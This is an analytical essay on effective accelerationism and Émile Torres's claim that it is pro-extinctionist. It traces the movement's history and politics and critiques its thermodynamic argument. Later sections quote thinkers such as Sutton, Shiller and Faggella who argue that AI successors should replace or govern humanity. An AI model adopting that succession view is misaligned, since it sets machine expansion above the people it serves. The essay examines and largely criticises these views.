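# Émile Torres's charge that effective accelerationism is pro-extinctionist

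## The movement, its founder and its critic

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a technology movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible and with little regulation. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that e/acc and several related schools of thought in Silicon Valley accept or even welcome the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by machines or other successors, and that this amounts to "pro-extinctionism". That argument often combines three claims that need separate answers: that e/acc is indifferent to whether minds are biological, that it wants humanity replaced, and that it says so openly.

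### Beginnings on Twitter

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the new movement in a post. The public learned a year and a half later that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the announcement called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and its writer later admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost". The ideas had come out of conversations between Jezos and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. In an early 2023 conversation, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), bayeslord remembered audiences of five or ten people, maybe twenty, at three or four in the morning. By the end of 2023 the sessions drew up to 10,000 listeners, The Free Press reported.

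The movement's written statements came second. In an interview published as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, Verdon recalled writing a first blog post on the newsletter platform Substack, then a follow-up with more of the principles around the time he was starting a company. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), dated 10 July 2022, is the main statement of the philosophy. It sets out in point form an argument that starts from thermodynamics and ends with a civilization spreading to the stars.

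The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. EA began with charitable giving and has since devoted much of its effort to the risk of AI destroying humanity. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in the 2023 conversation. He said a friend known as Zesty coined the name.

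Jezos and bayeslord also had more serious motives. Jezos had technically talented friends who had become depressed from reading so much about AI doom, and wanted to give them a culture that treated building things as good. Bayeslord had been reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", and read it as recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government as necessary to keep civilization stable. Bayeslord called this summary "super paraphrasing", and it is a loose one. People in Bostrom's intellectual circle, notably the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, were meanwhile gaining money and political access, and bayeslord did not want to live in the world that would result.

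In that conversation, Bayeslord explained that the founders didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they just published their principles, and found that "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area". E/acc has little written doctrine, which its founders came to see as an advantage. Anyone who wants to attribute a view to the movement has to work from a few short texts and a great many posts.

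### Guillaume Verdon

On 1 December 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Jezos account in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). The magazine had matched details that Jezos let slip online to public facts about Verdon, then asked Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, to compare recordings of the two voices. Grigoras found it about 2.95 million times more likely that the speaker in one Jezos recording was Verdon than that it was anyone else. Verdon confirmed in an interview that the account was his. He also told Forbes that the aim was to increase the "scope and scale" of civilization, measured by how much energy it produces and uses.

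Verdon is Canadian and was 31 at the time. According to The Free Press, he has a doctorate in applied mathematics and quantum information and spent three years as a research scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, the company's experimental laboratory.

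Verdon founded his start-up, Extropic, in 2022 and announced $14.1 million in seed funding shortly after Forbes named him. The Free Press called it a quantum computing firm, which seems to be a carry-over from his earlier career, while Forbes described its product as AI hardware and Lonsdale called it thermal computing. The last two descriptions are compatible, because Extropic wants to use the random jitter that heat causes in a circuit, which ordinary chips suppress, for the kind of calculation AI needs. Verdon draws on his physics in both the product and the philosophy. He has an interest in the outcome because he sells AI hardware and founded a movement that calls for more AI and more energy use, but that has no bearing on whether the philosophy is pro-extinctionist.

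### What e/acc asks for

In practice, supporters want companies to build AI faster and release it openly, so that no handful of corporations controls it, and governments not to interfere. In December 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, summed up this programme as progress with "no guardrails or gatekeepers". During the early 2023 conversation, one speaker cheered the leak of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, onto a file-sharing network, and called for more leaks.

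The dislike of regulation rests on an argument Jezos made in that conversation, that society is too complicated for anyone to steer from the top and that a system that tries many things at once will adapt faster than one that follows a single plan. He cited the pandemic, when China adopted one policy for the whole country while American states each set their own and could learn from the differences. He granted that more variety brings "more potential for downside".

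The movement calls its opponents "decels" (for decelerationists) and "doomers", in practice meaning AI safety researchers, effective altruists and regulators. But Bayeslord, one of the founders, publicly complained about the idea that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and called "reliability engineering" valuable. According to The New Atlantis, the founders object to letting fear guide the technology.

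E/acc borrowed part of its vocabulary from earlier accelerationism. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* traces modern accelerationism to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which Sadie Plant set up at Warwick University in 1993. The philosopher Nick Land became the dominant influence in the unit. He wrote that capitalism and AI would accelerate together into a "techno-capital singularity", a point past which humans could no longer contain technology. A slightly altered version of the phrase appears in e/acc's founding text, and a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

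Land's followers could be openly indifferent or hostile to humanity, and Land later endorsed far-right ideas about race, whereas e/acc promotes optimism. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, defended e/acc as nonpartisan and described himself as a moderate Democrat. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by a veteran of the older scene, gladly welcomed this as an admission that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism". E/acc has no part in the violent far-right accelerationism that hopes to hasten social collapse. *The No-Human Future*, an essay for Aeon magazine, distinguishes that kind from technological accelerationism.

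E/acc borrows terms from Land, but that is weak evidence that it shares his conclusions. Torres's charge has to be supported by what e/acc's own proponents have written.

### From a joke to a lobby

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part in that early 2023 conversation and was unsure whether he counted as a "full" effective accelerationist. He said that stagnation had been the world's main problem since the 1970s and that the world needed more technology and economic growth, so "we need to slam the throttle forward". When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it."

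Andreessen's definition includes nothing about machines succeeding humans or minds leaving biology behind. A few minutes earlier Jezos had mentioned his own "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", yet he was happy to accept a supporter who wanted only growth. From then on the label covered at least two things, a cosmic philosophy and a simple enthusiasm for progress, and people could adopt it out of enthusiasm without having read any of the philosophy.

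Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile and in October 2023 published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". Tan signalled his support and invested in Extropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, never took the label but joked to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me". In November hundreds of people attended a party called "Keep AI Open" at a San Francisco nightclub, under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die".

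Later that month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday he was back and the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Two of those directors had ties to effective altruism, and much of the press described the dispute as a battle between EA and e/acc. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which regards both philosophies as a thin cover for the industry's usual impulses, says the phrase entered the mainstream during this episode. The framing went too far in places. The Free Press quoted an unnamed source as saying that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", but a threat to leave with a popular boss is poor evidence of anyone's philosophy. Still, the US government had noticed the movement by December, when the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of "effective acceleration" that "we can't embrace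 that with AI".

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had, and still has, little visible organization. A pronatalist campaigner named Collins, who went looking for allies in the movement, told The Independent that it did not seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that".

The movement's supporters found an institutional base in the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. The investor David Sacks became the White House's AI and crypto czar, and UnHerd (2025) described a Washington faction of "accelerationists" around Sacks and Andreessen, opposed to the effective altruists who had influenced the Biden administration. That July the administration published an AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) named Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former investor at Andreessen Horowitz, as the men behind it, and another Fortune report (2025) called its launch a "victory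 lap" for the accelerationists. Tech Policy Press also linked accelerationist ideas to government, quoting Andreessen's manifesto on "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

Leading the Future, an election fund backed by $100 million, launched in August 2025 to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules, Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. The fund is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on American elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and the same again from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman.

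The money has not produced the intended results. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that effective accelerationists damaged their own cause by backing Trump. According to the Revolving Door Project, Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 and moved to a presidential advisory council on science and technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the accelerationists' "declining influence" as the White House drew up plans for safety evaluations of the most advanced models.

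Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs, facing a backlash from both parties, had changed tactics by late October, before the November 2026 midterm elections. Most of the Republicans they backed lost anyway, and so did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By Gage's count, the pro-industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that want AI under tighter control spent $44.4 million.

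Not all of this is the history of e/acc, because "accelerationist" has become a loose word for anyone who wants fast AI and light rules. A super PAC donor who fits that description may have no opinion about the thermodynamic destiny of the universe. Andreessen is the clearest link between e/acc and this broader group. The spread of the label still makes Torres's charge more important, since in 2022 it would have applied to only a few people on a late-night audio call.

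### Émile Torres and the TESCREAL label

Torres, who uses the pronoun they, is a historian of ideas about human extinction who wrote *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. In late 2023, while a postdoctoral fellow at Case Western Reserve University, they discussed e/acc on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in the episode *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*. They also wrote about the movement that December in a Truthdig essay, *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. They now publish a newsletter, where in October Torres (2026) was still warning about the reach of effective altruism in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*

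Torres used to be a longtermist, someone who believes that shaping the far future is a key moral priority because the people who might live then could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Torres therefore knows this literature from the inside, and now writes about it as a committed opponent. Both facts matter when Torres paraphrases other people's positions.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres considers transhumanism the backbone of the group. It is the project of using technology to re-engineer humans, for instance to extend life indefinitely or raise intelligence far beyond its present range. The Extropians, who leaned libertarian, formed the first organized transhumanist movement around 1990.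 Singularitarians expect a moment when technological change becomes too fast to comprehend, and cosmists want to carry the project into space and rebuild galaxies. The Rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, set out to teach the clear thinking that such a future would need.

Many of these visions end with the posthuman, a successor to present-day humans. The word can mean a radically altered descendant, a human mind uploaded to a computer, or an AI that was never human, and someone who looks forward to the first may be appalled by the last.

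Torres's case for treating the seven as one tradition rests largely on the members they had in common. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement, became a leading singularitarian and then founded Rationalism. Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, were on the same Extropian mailing list. This overlap is good evidence of common ancestry but weaker evidence of common belief, and Torres says on the podcast that plenty of effective altruists think longtermism is "nuts".

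The TESCREAL acronym has no letter for e/acc, but Torres regards the movement as a later offshoot of the same ideologies. Roose, who has no stake in the acronym, also compared e/acc to the transhumanists and Extropians. The founders would object to this grouping. They named their movement to mock effective altruism, and their founding text sets e/acc "in contrast to transhumanism", which they consider too attached to the human form. Torres does not find that last difference reassuring.

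Like Torres, Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at MIT and director of a safety advocacy group, saw e/acc as a threat to the species. In December 2023 he told Roose that it was a "dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI".

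## The argument from thermodynamics to indifference about biology

Jezos and bayeslord describe *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as "quickly put together". It refers readers to an earlier statement of e/acc, "the original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer, which was online by 2 June 2022. But *Notes* contains the thermodynamic argument, and both critics and sympathizers quote it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

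1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source can settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
2. Evolution is a special case of this, because more replicators use up more free energy. Intelligence speeds the process up by finding patterns that lead to resources. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, in which firms and states compete and resources go to those most useful to civilization.
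3. People should help the process along. They should follow the "will of the universe", a supposed thermodynamic bias towards larger, smarter civilizations that capture more energy.
4. Since the aim is for intelligence to grow, what it is made of doesn't matter. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living tissue as the material in which a mind runs.
5. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system. To spread to the stars, intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware, and working directly on that move is one of the best ways to speed up growth.

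Jezos and bayeslord never explain why following the will of the universe should make biology unimportant, so the "since" in the fourth step is a reconstruction.

### What England's equations show

England's work builds on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. Friction brings a rolling ball to a stop and warms the carpet slightly. For the reverse to happen, the atoms of the carpet would have to return that heat as a well-aimed push, which is possible but absurdly unlikely. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, give the exact relation, which in simplified notation is:

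P(reverse path) / P(forward path) = exp(−βΔQ)

A path is a complete history of the positions and velocities of all the particles. P(forward path) is the probability that the system follows that history from a given start, and P(reverse path) is the probability that it retraces its steps once someone flips every velocity and runs any outside driving force backwards. ΔQ is the heat released into the surroundings. β is 1/kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, so βΔQ is the heat in units of kT, roughly the energy of one molecule's thermal motion.

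Nobody can track every particle in a bacterium, so England derived a version for states that an observer can recognize, such as "one bacterium" (I) and "two bacteria" (II). The mathematical physicist David Ruelle quotes the bound from England's 2013 paper, as Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, sets it out:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS_int ≥ 0

Here ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released in going from I to II, π(I→II) is the probability of that change within a given time, π(II→I) is the probability of the reverse change in the same time, and ΔS_int is the increase in the system's internal entropy.

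Suppose a process releases 10 kT of heat and leaves the internal entropy unchanged. The first term is 10 and the last is 0, so the logarithm can't be lower than −10. The process is therefore at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. If it released 5 kT instead, the limit would be e^5, or about 148.

The bound compares each process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't show that the 10 kT process is more likely to happen than the 5 kT one. The 10 kT process could have a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening and the 5 kT process an even chance without either violating the bound. A process can also release a great deal of heat and still fall far short of its limit, for instance by cycling through the same states. *Origins of Life* (2017), a review of the physics of how life began, correctly infers that the more irreversible a process is, the more entropy it must produce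 at a minimum. Jezos and bayeslord instead infer that a process is likely because it produces entropy, which the bound doesn't support.

England treated the heat that replicators release as waste. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), an early version of the 2013 paper, England called the bound "simply a precise statement of the Second Law of Thermodynamics" and applied it to real replicators. A dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat for something that grows so fast and falls apart so slowly, and England admired it for wasting so little. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the actual reaction releases about 10. DNA is far more durable, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release 16, which is more than it can supply. Under the bound, a replicator that dissipates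 more heat has the potential to grow faster, but it won't necessarily do so.

The e/acc claim gets more support from the adaptation paper, which does compare two different outcomes, II and III, that could follow from the same start. Perunov, Marsland and England argue that driven matter has a general tendency to organize itself into states that form through unusually reliable absorption and dissipation of energy. Their formula, again in simplified notation, is:

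ln[P(II) / P(III)] = Δln Ω + ln[R(II) / R(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as an outcome, which favors disordered outcomes. R is the probability of returning to the start, which is high when there are few barriers in either direction. Ψ is the average heat dissipated on the way, in units of kT, and Φ accounts for how much that heat varies from one history to another. Jezos and bayeslord in effect consider only Ψ. But according to Perunov and colleagues, the theory does not predict that maximizing Ψ alone makes an outcome likely.

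Perunov, Marsland and England illustrate the tendency with a particle that sits between two other positions, behind barriers of equal height. When an outside force makes the energy of the left-hand position and its barrier oscillate, the particle starts to favour the left. Its leftward hops reliably release heat and its rightward hops release none, so in this example the particle does favour the direction that dissipates energy. But they "contrive" the example so that the chance of hopping back is the same from both sides. Nothing ensures this in an ecosystem or an economy. In the version published in *Physical Review X* (2016), they mention only "a possible analogy" with evolutionary adaptation.

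England also cautioned in a 2015 paper against assuming that dissipation always increases over time, because the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A commenter quotes the paper under the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

### Trees, planets and black holes

The post accepts England's derivation and examines how widely it applies. The theory requires a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and has an outside force doing work on it. Earth qualifies because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into cold space, but the universe as a whole doesn't, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. The "will of the universe" therefore extends the theory to the one system where it most clearly fails to apply.

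The theory predicts little even on Earth. In the post's simplest example, a tree and a patch of bare soil turn about the same amount of sunlight into heat, so dissipation gives little reason to expect a tree rather than bare soil. A commenter thought the tree would turn more sunlight into heat, and the author agreed that the result might depend on details like the colour of the soil. Mercury has no life, yet it dissipates roughly as much solar energy as Earth because its closeness to the Sun makes up for its smaller size. The other terms of the formula cover the chemical differences between the two planets, but nobody can calculate those terms for a whole planet.

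Entropy is also a strange measure of success, because if the universe did have a will to produce it, it would favor black holes over life. Apart from the cosmic event horizon, black holes account for nearly all the entropy in the observable universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that throwing a supply of nutrients into an ordinary stellar black hole would create more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could by eating it.

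In Truthdig, Torres calls England's theory "highly speculative" and complains that Verdon presents it as established science. The criticism is fair for the idea that dissipation explains life, but too harsh for the bound. Ruelle rederived the bound by a different route and found that it rested on "serious physical ideas", though he said England's discussion of biology deserved further scrutiny. Jezos and bayeslord turned a sound result and a tentative hypothesis into a law of cosmic history. But we can't infer what they want to happen to humanity from their bad physics, because people can base either terrible or harmless aims on a misread equation.

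### From "is" to "ought"

Torres objects that Verdon moves straight from how things are to how they should be, a mistake that Torres thinks any philosophy undergraduate would spot. Even if the universe tends towards ever larger civilizations, it doesn't follow that anyone should help bring them about. The point goes back to David Hume, who noted in the eighteenth century that facts alone never establish what we should do, since we also need a premise about what is worth wanting.

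A reader made the same objection in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The reader imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor then spends the visit explaining nitrogen mineralization. Even if the science is all correct, it isn't a reason to let her die.

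The LessWrong post also points out that if people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, it can't be a very strong one. People can't choose whether to obey gravity, for example. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that thermodynamics determines the outcome but we can affect how soon it comes. They would then still need a reason to hurry that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

A reader asked whether e/acc would also have us stop fighting viruses, and another commenter gave the best reply. The commenter said the idea was that life, which captures free energy to preserve its own state, is worth expanding, and that nobody was proposing to let things happen because the universe wills them. On this view, a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad because humans have the best chance of taking life to other planets.

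This avoids the fallacy, because it adds the missing premise that life is good and more of it is better. It also fits the parts of the text where Jezos and bayeslord speak of maintaining "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". But the case for e/acc then rests entirely on that value judgement, so someone who cares about human beings in particular, and not about life in general, can accept every equation and still reject e/acc.

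The reply also implies that if humans matter because they are the best carriers of life, that reason for protecting them no longer applies once machines carry it better. The commenter didn't think the case for machines was clear-cut, because an AI would need a deep drive to replicate itself and DNA-based life has a head start of millions of years.

It's also unclear what is supposed to grow. Torres says that e/acc wants to maximize energy consumption, while the founding text speaks of finding free energy and "converting it to utility at grander and grander scales". A civilization that burned the output of a star in empty furnaces would consume a huge amount of energy but presumably produce little utility. Torres's summary has some basis, because Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. And "utility" in the text doesn't seem to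 mean happiness. Jezos and bayeslord never define it, at one point write "utility/energy" as if the two were much the same, and mostly use the word for whatever helps a civilization maintain itself and grow. Still, they offer no argument connecting their physics, which is about turning free energy into entropy, to their goal of turning it into utility.

### Humans alongside machines, or machines alone

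The founding text openly states that e/acc is indifferent to whether minds are biological, so that claim is not in dispute. Jezos and bayeslord think this indifference sets them apart from transhumanism. Torres replies that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology either, and want to create or become a new species that may be entirely non-biological. If Torres is right, the indifference is less distinctive than Jezos and bayeslord think. It is also compatible with caring a great deal about people, since someone who doesn't mind whether minds are biological needn't want biological humans to die out.

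The goal of growth doesn't determine whether slower replicators survive. To defend free competition, Jezos and bayeslord cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Take 100 slow replicators that leave one copy each and 100 fast ones that leave three. The average is two copies. The next generation has 100 slow and 300 fast replicators, so the average rises to 2.5 even though the number of slow ones hasn't changed. Now suppose there is only room for 200. The next generation has 50 slow and 150 fast, the average is again 2.5, and after a few more rounds the slow ones are nearly gone. The average rises by the same amount whether the slow replicators survive or not.

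If humans are the slow replicators, what happens to them depends heavily on how much room there is. By e/acc's own account there is plenty, since most free energy is far away. Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilization spreading through space could leave the planet to humans and give up almost no energy. But somebody would have to ensure that it did, and Jezos and bayeslord distrust the kind of top-down control that could reserve a planet. One reader commented that they could never survive economic competition with AIs that had nanotechnology, and therefore wanted a world without that competition. This seems a more serious worry than the line about biology. The text expresses no wish to remove humans, but it also proposes no way to protect them if they are outcompeted.

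Its other remarks about humanity point in different directions. It describes only "parts of e/acc" as post-humanist, giving Beff as the example. It says the move to non-biological hardware is needed "in order to spread to the stars", which leaves open whether anyone who stays on Earth has to make that move, and whether the travellers would be uploaded humans or new AIs. Jezos and bayeslord also argue that if every species had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself", our own intelligence would never have appeared. Both branches can survive a fork, but they don't always. *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with several other human species, all now extinct.

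In the harshest passage, Jezos and bayeslord write that for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is "counter-productive". That goes beyond indifference, because it treats the human form as a handicap. They expect people to look back on such attachment as we look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But they are rejecting *perpetual* attachment, and a few lines later they attack the idea of keeping humanity "in our current state in a static equilibrium". Someone can want humanity to change, or to live alongside other forms of intelligence, without wanting it to go extinct.

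Some sympathizers took the argument that way. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Giulio Prisco, a veteran of the Extropian mailing list, agreed that we should align with the will of the universe and eventually move to new substrates. But he also wanted humans to expand into the solar system this century, and he suspected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics. Studio Dirt summarizes an e/acc manifesto as calling for stewardship that would ensure the survival of "not just human consciousness" but also whatever consciousness comes next.

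All of this assumes that the machines will be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord want to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, and they posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Philosophers use the term "zombie" for a being that acts as if it were conscious but experiences nothing. Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence because it will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage".

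The founders give no evidence for this. A reader asked why optimization should require experience, and whether a system without it wouldn't use less energy. England's physics can't settle the question. Ruelle points out that for the rough estimates used in England's bound, it makes no difference whether the bacteria are alive or dead, so the bound can hardly show that a conscious machine would outcompete an unconscious one. If the founders are wrong, their programme could fill the galaxy with machines that use a lot of energy and experience nothing. Bostrom, whose work helped provoke bayeslord into starting e/acc, counts the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe.

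## How Torres gets from indifference to pro-extinctionism

In December 2023 Torres already thought e/acc was dangerous but didn't yet call it pro-extinctionist. In their Truthdig essay that month, they treated its quarrel with longtermism as a family dispute. They wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet square, the two would be about an inch apart and about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies the harms AI is already causing. On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, they worried that marginalized communities would end up worse off, "if not outright exterminated", a grave accusation but one about some people rather than the whole species.

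Torres introduced the term "pro-extinctionism" on 4 April 2024, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. They described three sorts of people who might prefer human extinction: pessimists who think life contains too much suffering, environmentalists who think humanity is wrecking the biosphere, and a group in Silicon Valley who would be content for intelligent machines to replace us. Torres called e/acc "an especially insidious version" of accelerationism and summed up its attitude as "If humanity perishes in the process, so be it". They then applied the new term to all of these groups, including e/acc: "Everyone mentioned above falls on the spectrum of 'pro-extinctionism'".

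However, "so be it" is Torres's paraphrase, and the e/acc statements Torres quotes are weaker. One, from a newsletter, is that the ideology "isn't human-centric". In another, Verdon agrees that the consciousness he wants to preserve needn't be human. Torres concludes that e/acc members have at times "been explicit that humanity might not have any place" in their future.

Over the next year or so, Torres broadened the charge, and e/acc became one example among many. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (April 2025), they attributed a "pro-extinctionist stance" to Silicon Valley in general, without naming e/acc. That June, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, they listed accelerationism with transhumanism and longtermism as ideologies closely tied to pro-extinctionism. In July, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) described the views of Peter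 Thiel, Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others as "overtly pro-extinctionist", again without naming e/acc. Torres doesn't call e/acc "openly" pro-extinctionist in any of these five essays. They come closest in April 2024, in a sentence that uses the word "explicit" but also contains "might".

By September 2025 Torres had also published a newsletter piece with a blunter title, "Meet the Radical Silicon Valley Pro-Extinctionists!" According to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), it profiles Verdon, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Google co-founder Larry Page and several others. Torres qualifies the label in at least one case, answering "Kind of" to the question of whether Altman's hope of uploading his brain is a form of pro-extinctionism.

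Torres has continued the wider campaign since then. Jacobin (2025) interviewed Torres about tech leaders who see replacing humans with digital posthumans as progress, with Elon Musk and Thiel as the main examples. The Nation's *Émile Torres* page lists a July 2026 essay on the push to digitize the whole world, "including humanity itself".

### Two kinds of extinction

Torres's book on the subject distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, but only two matter to the case against Silicon Valley. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. A virus that killed everyone tomorrow would cause both, but if conscious machines outlived the last human, the extinction would be only terminal.

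The efilists, a tiny movement whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, want final extinction as part of an end to all life, because they believe all life suffers. The Silicon Valley group dreads final extinction because nobody would be left to settle the galaxies, but it accepts or welcomes terminal extinction once worthy successors exist. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because neither group's preferred future includes our species.

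This explains how somebody can campaign against "human extinction" and still be one of Torres's targets. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that a machine could therefore kill all eight billion of us and still leave "humanity" alive, if the machine counted as our descendant. Torres is right that this is confusing, because many people who agree that we must prevent human extinction would be surprised to learn that the term, defined this way, might not cover the death of everyone alive today.

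Torres then places attitudes to terminal extinction on a scale. One end is pro-extinctionism, which in its Silicon Valley form is the claim that successors should replace our species. The other end is what Torres calls extinction neutralism, the claim that it "doesn't much matter" whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. In the newsletter piece, Torres says that TESCREAL views fall between these two "almost without exception". Torres places Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, near the neutral end. Ord thinks that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity but, as Torres concedes, Ord never says that our species should then die out.

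On this scale, e/acc's founding text belongs near the neutral end. In it, Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome", so they oppose final extinction. They take no clear position on terminal extinction. Their complaint about staying anchored to the human form suggests a slight leaning towards replacement, but another e/acc passage, which Torres quoted in 2023, supports the opposite reading by calling for "pro-population growth policies".

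Torres would place it further toward pro-extinctionism. Their profile of Altman says that people like him "have no allegiance to the biological substrate (to humanity)" and are therefore neutralists at the very least. The phrase is nearly e/acc's own, but Torres added the words in parentheses, which change its meaning. A mother whose son had somehow become a computer program might love him as much as before. She would still have a strong allegiance to humanity, or at least to one member of it, without having any to the biological substrate.

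### People who do want replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller says outright that we should "engineer our extinction". He argues that resources are finite, and that the resources that keep a human alive could one day support artificial creatures with better lives. Once that is possible, he says, "the beneficent thing to do is to choose that our children be artificial".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial and reward, thinks AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it". He was already saying something similar in 2015, when, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he asked an audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed us all, and wondered whether it was so bad that humans weren't the final form of intelligent life.

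Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, says the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence should ultimately be a "Worthy Successor". He means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, control the government and decide the future of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. He says AI founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended.

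In the "Edgelord" essay, Torres applies the distinction between "is" and "ought" to statements like these. Sutton makes both kinds of claim, calling succession inevitable and telling us to embrace it. Faggella's claim is plainly an "ought", but it is about who rules, and people can live under a government they don't control. Only Shiller recommends that the species end, and he speaks of choosing different children, not of killing anyone.

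E/acc's founding text contains nothing like Shiller's sentence, so Torres needs a further argument to bring e/acc under the same heading.

### What it would cost to leave us the Earth

Torres claims that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice", and they support this with an argument about resources borrowed from Shiller. On this argument, humans would go on using up resources that posthumans could put to better use. Since we would also be superfluous, our successors would have "good reason to euthanize us".

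Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilization that captured all the rest would lose little more than a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output each year. Ord's figures, which Torres quoted in their first essay on e/acc, put humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts and the full capacity of the planet at about 10,000 times that, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Ord gives 4 × 10^46 watts for the whole universe, and a civilization that had harnessed all of it would give up about three parts in 10^30 by sparing Earth. If the reason for getting rid of us is that we use too much energy, it is a very bad reason at that scale.

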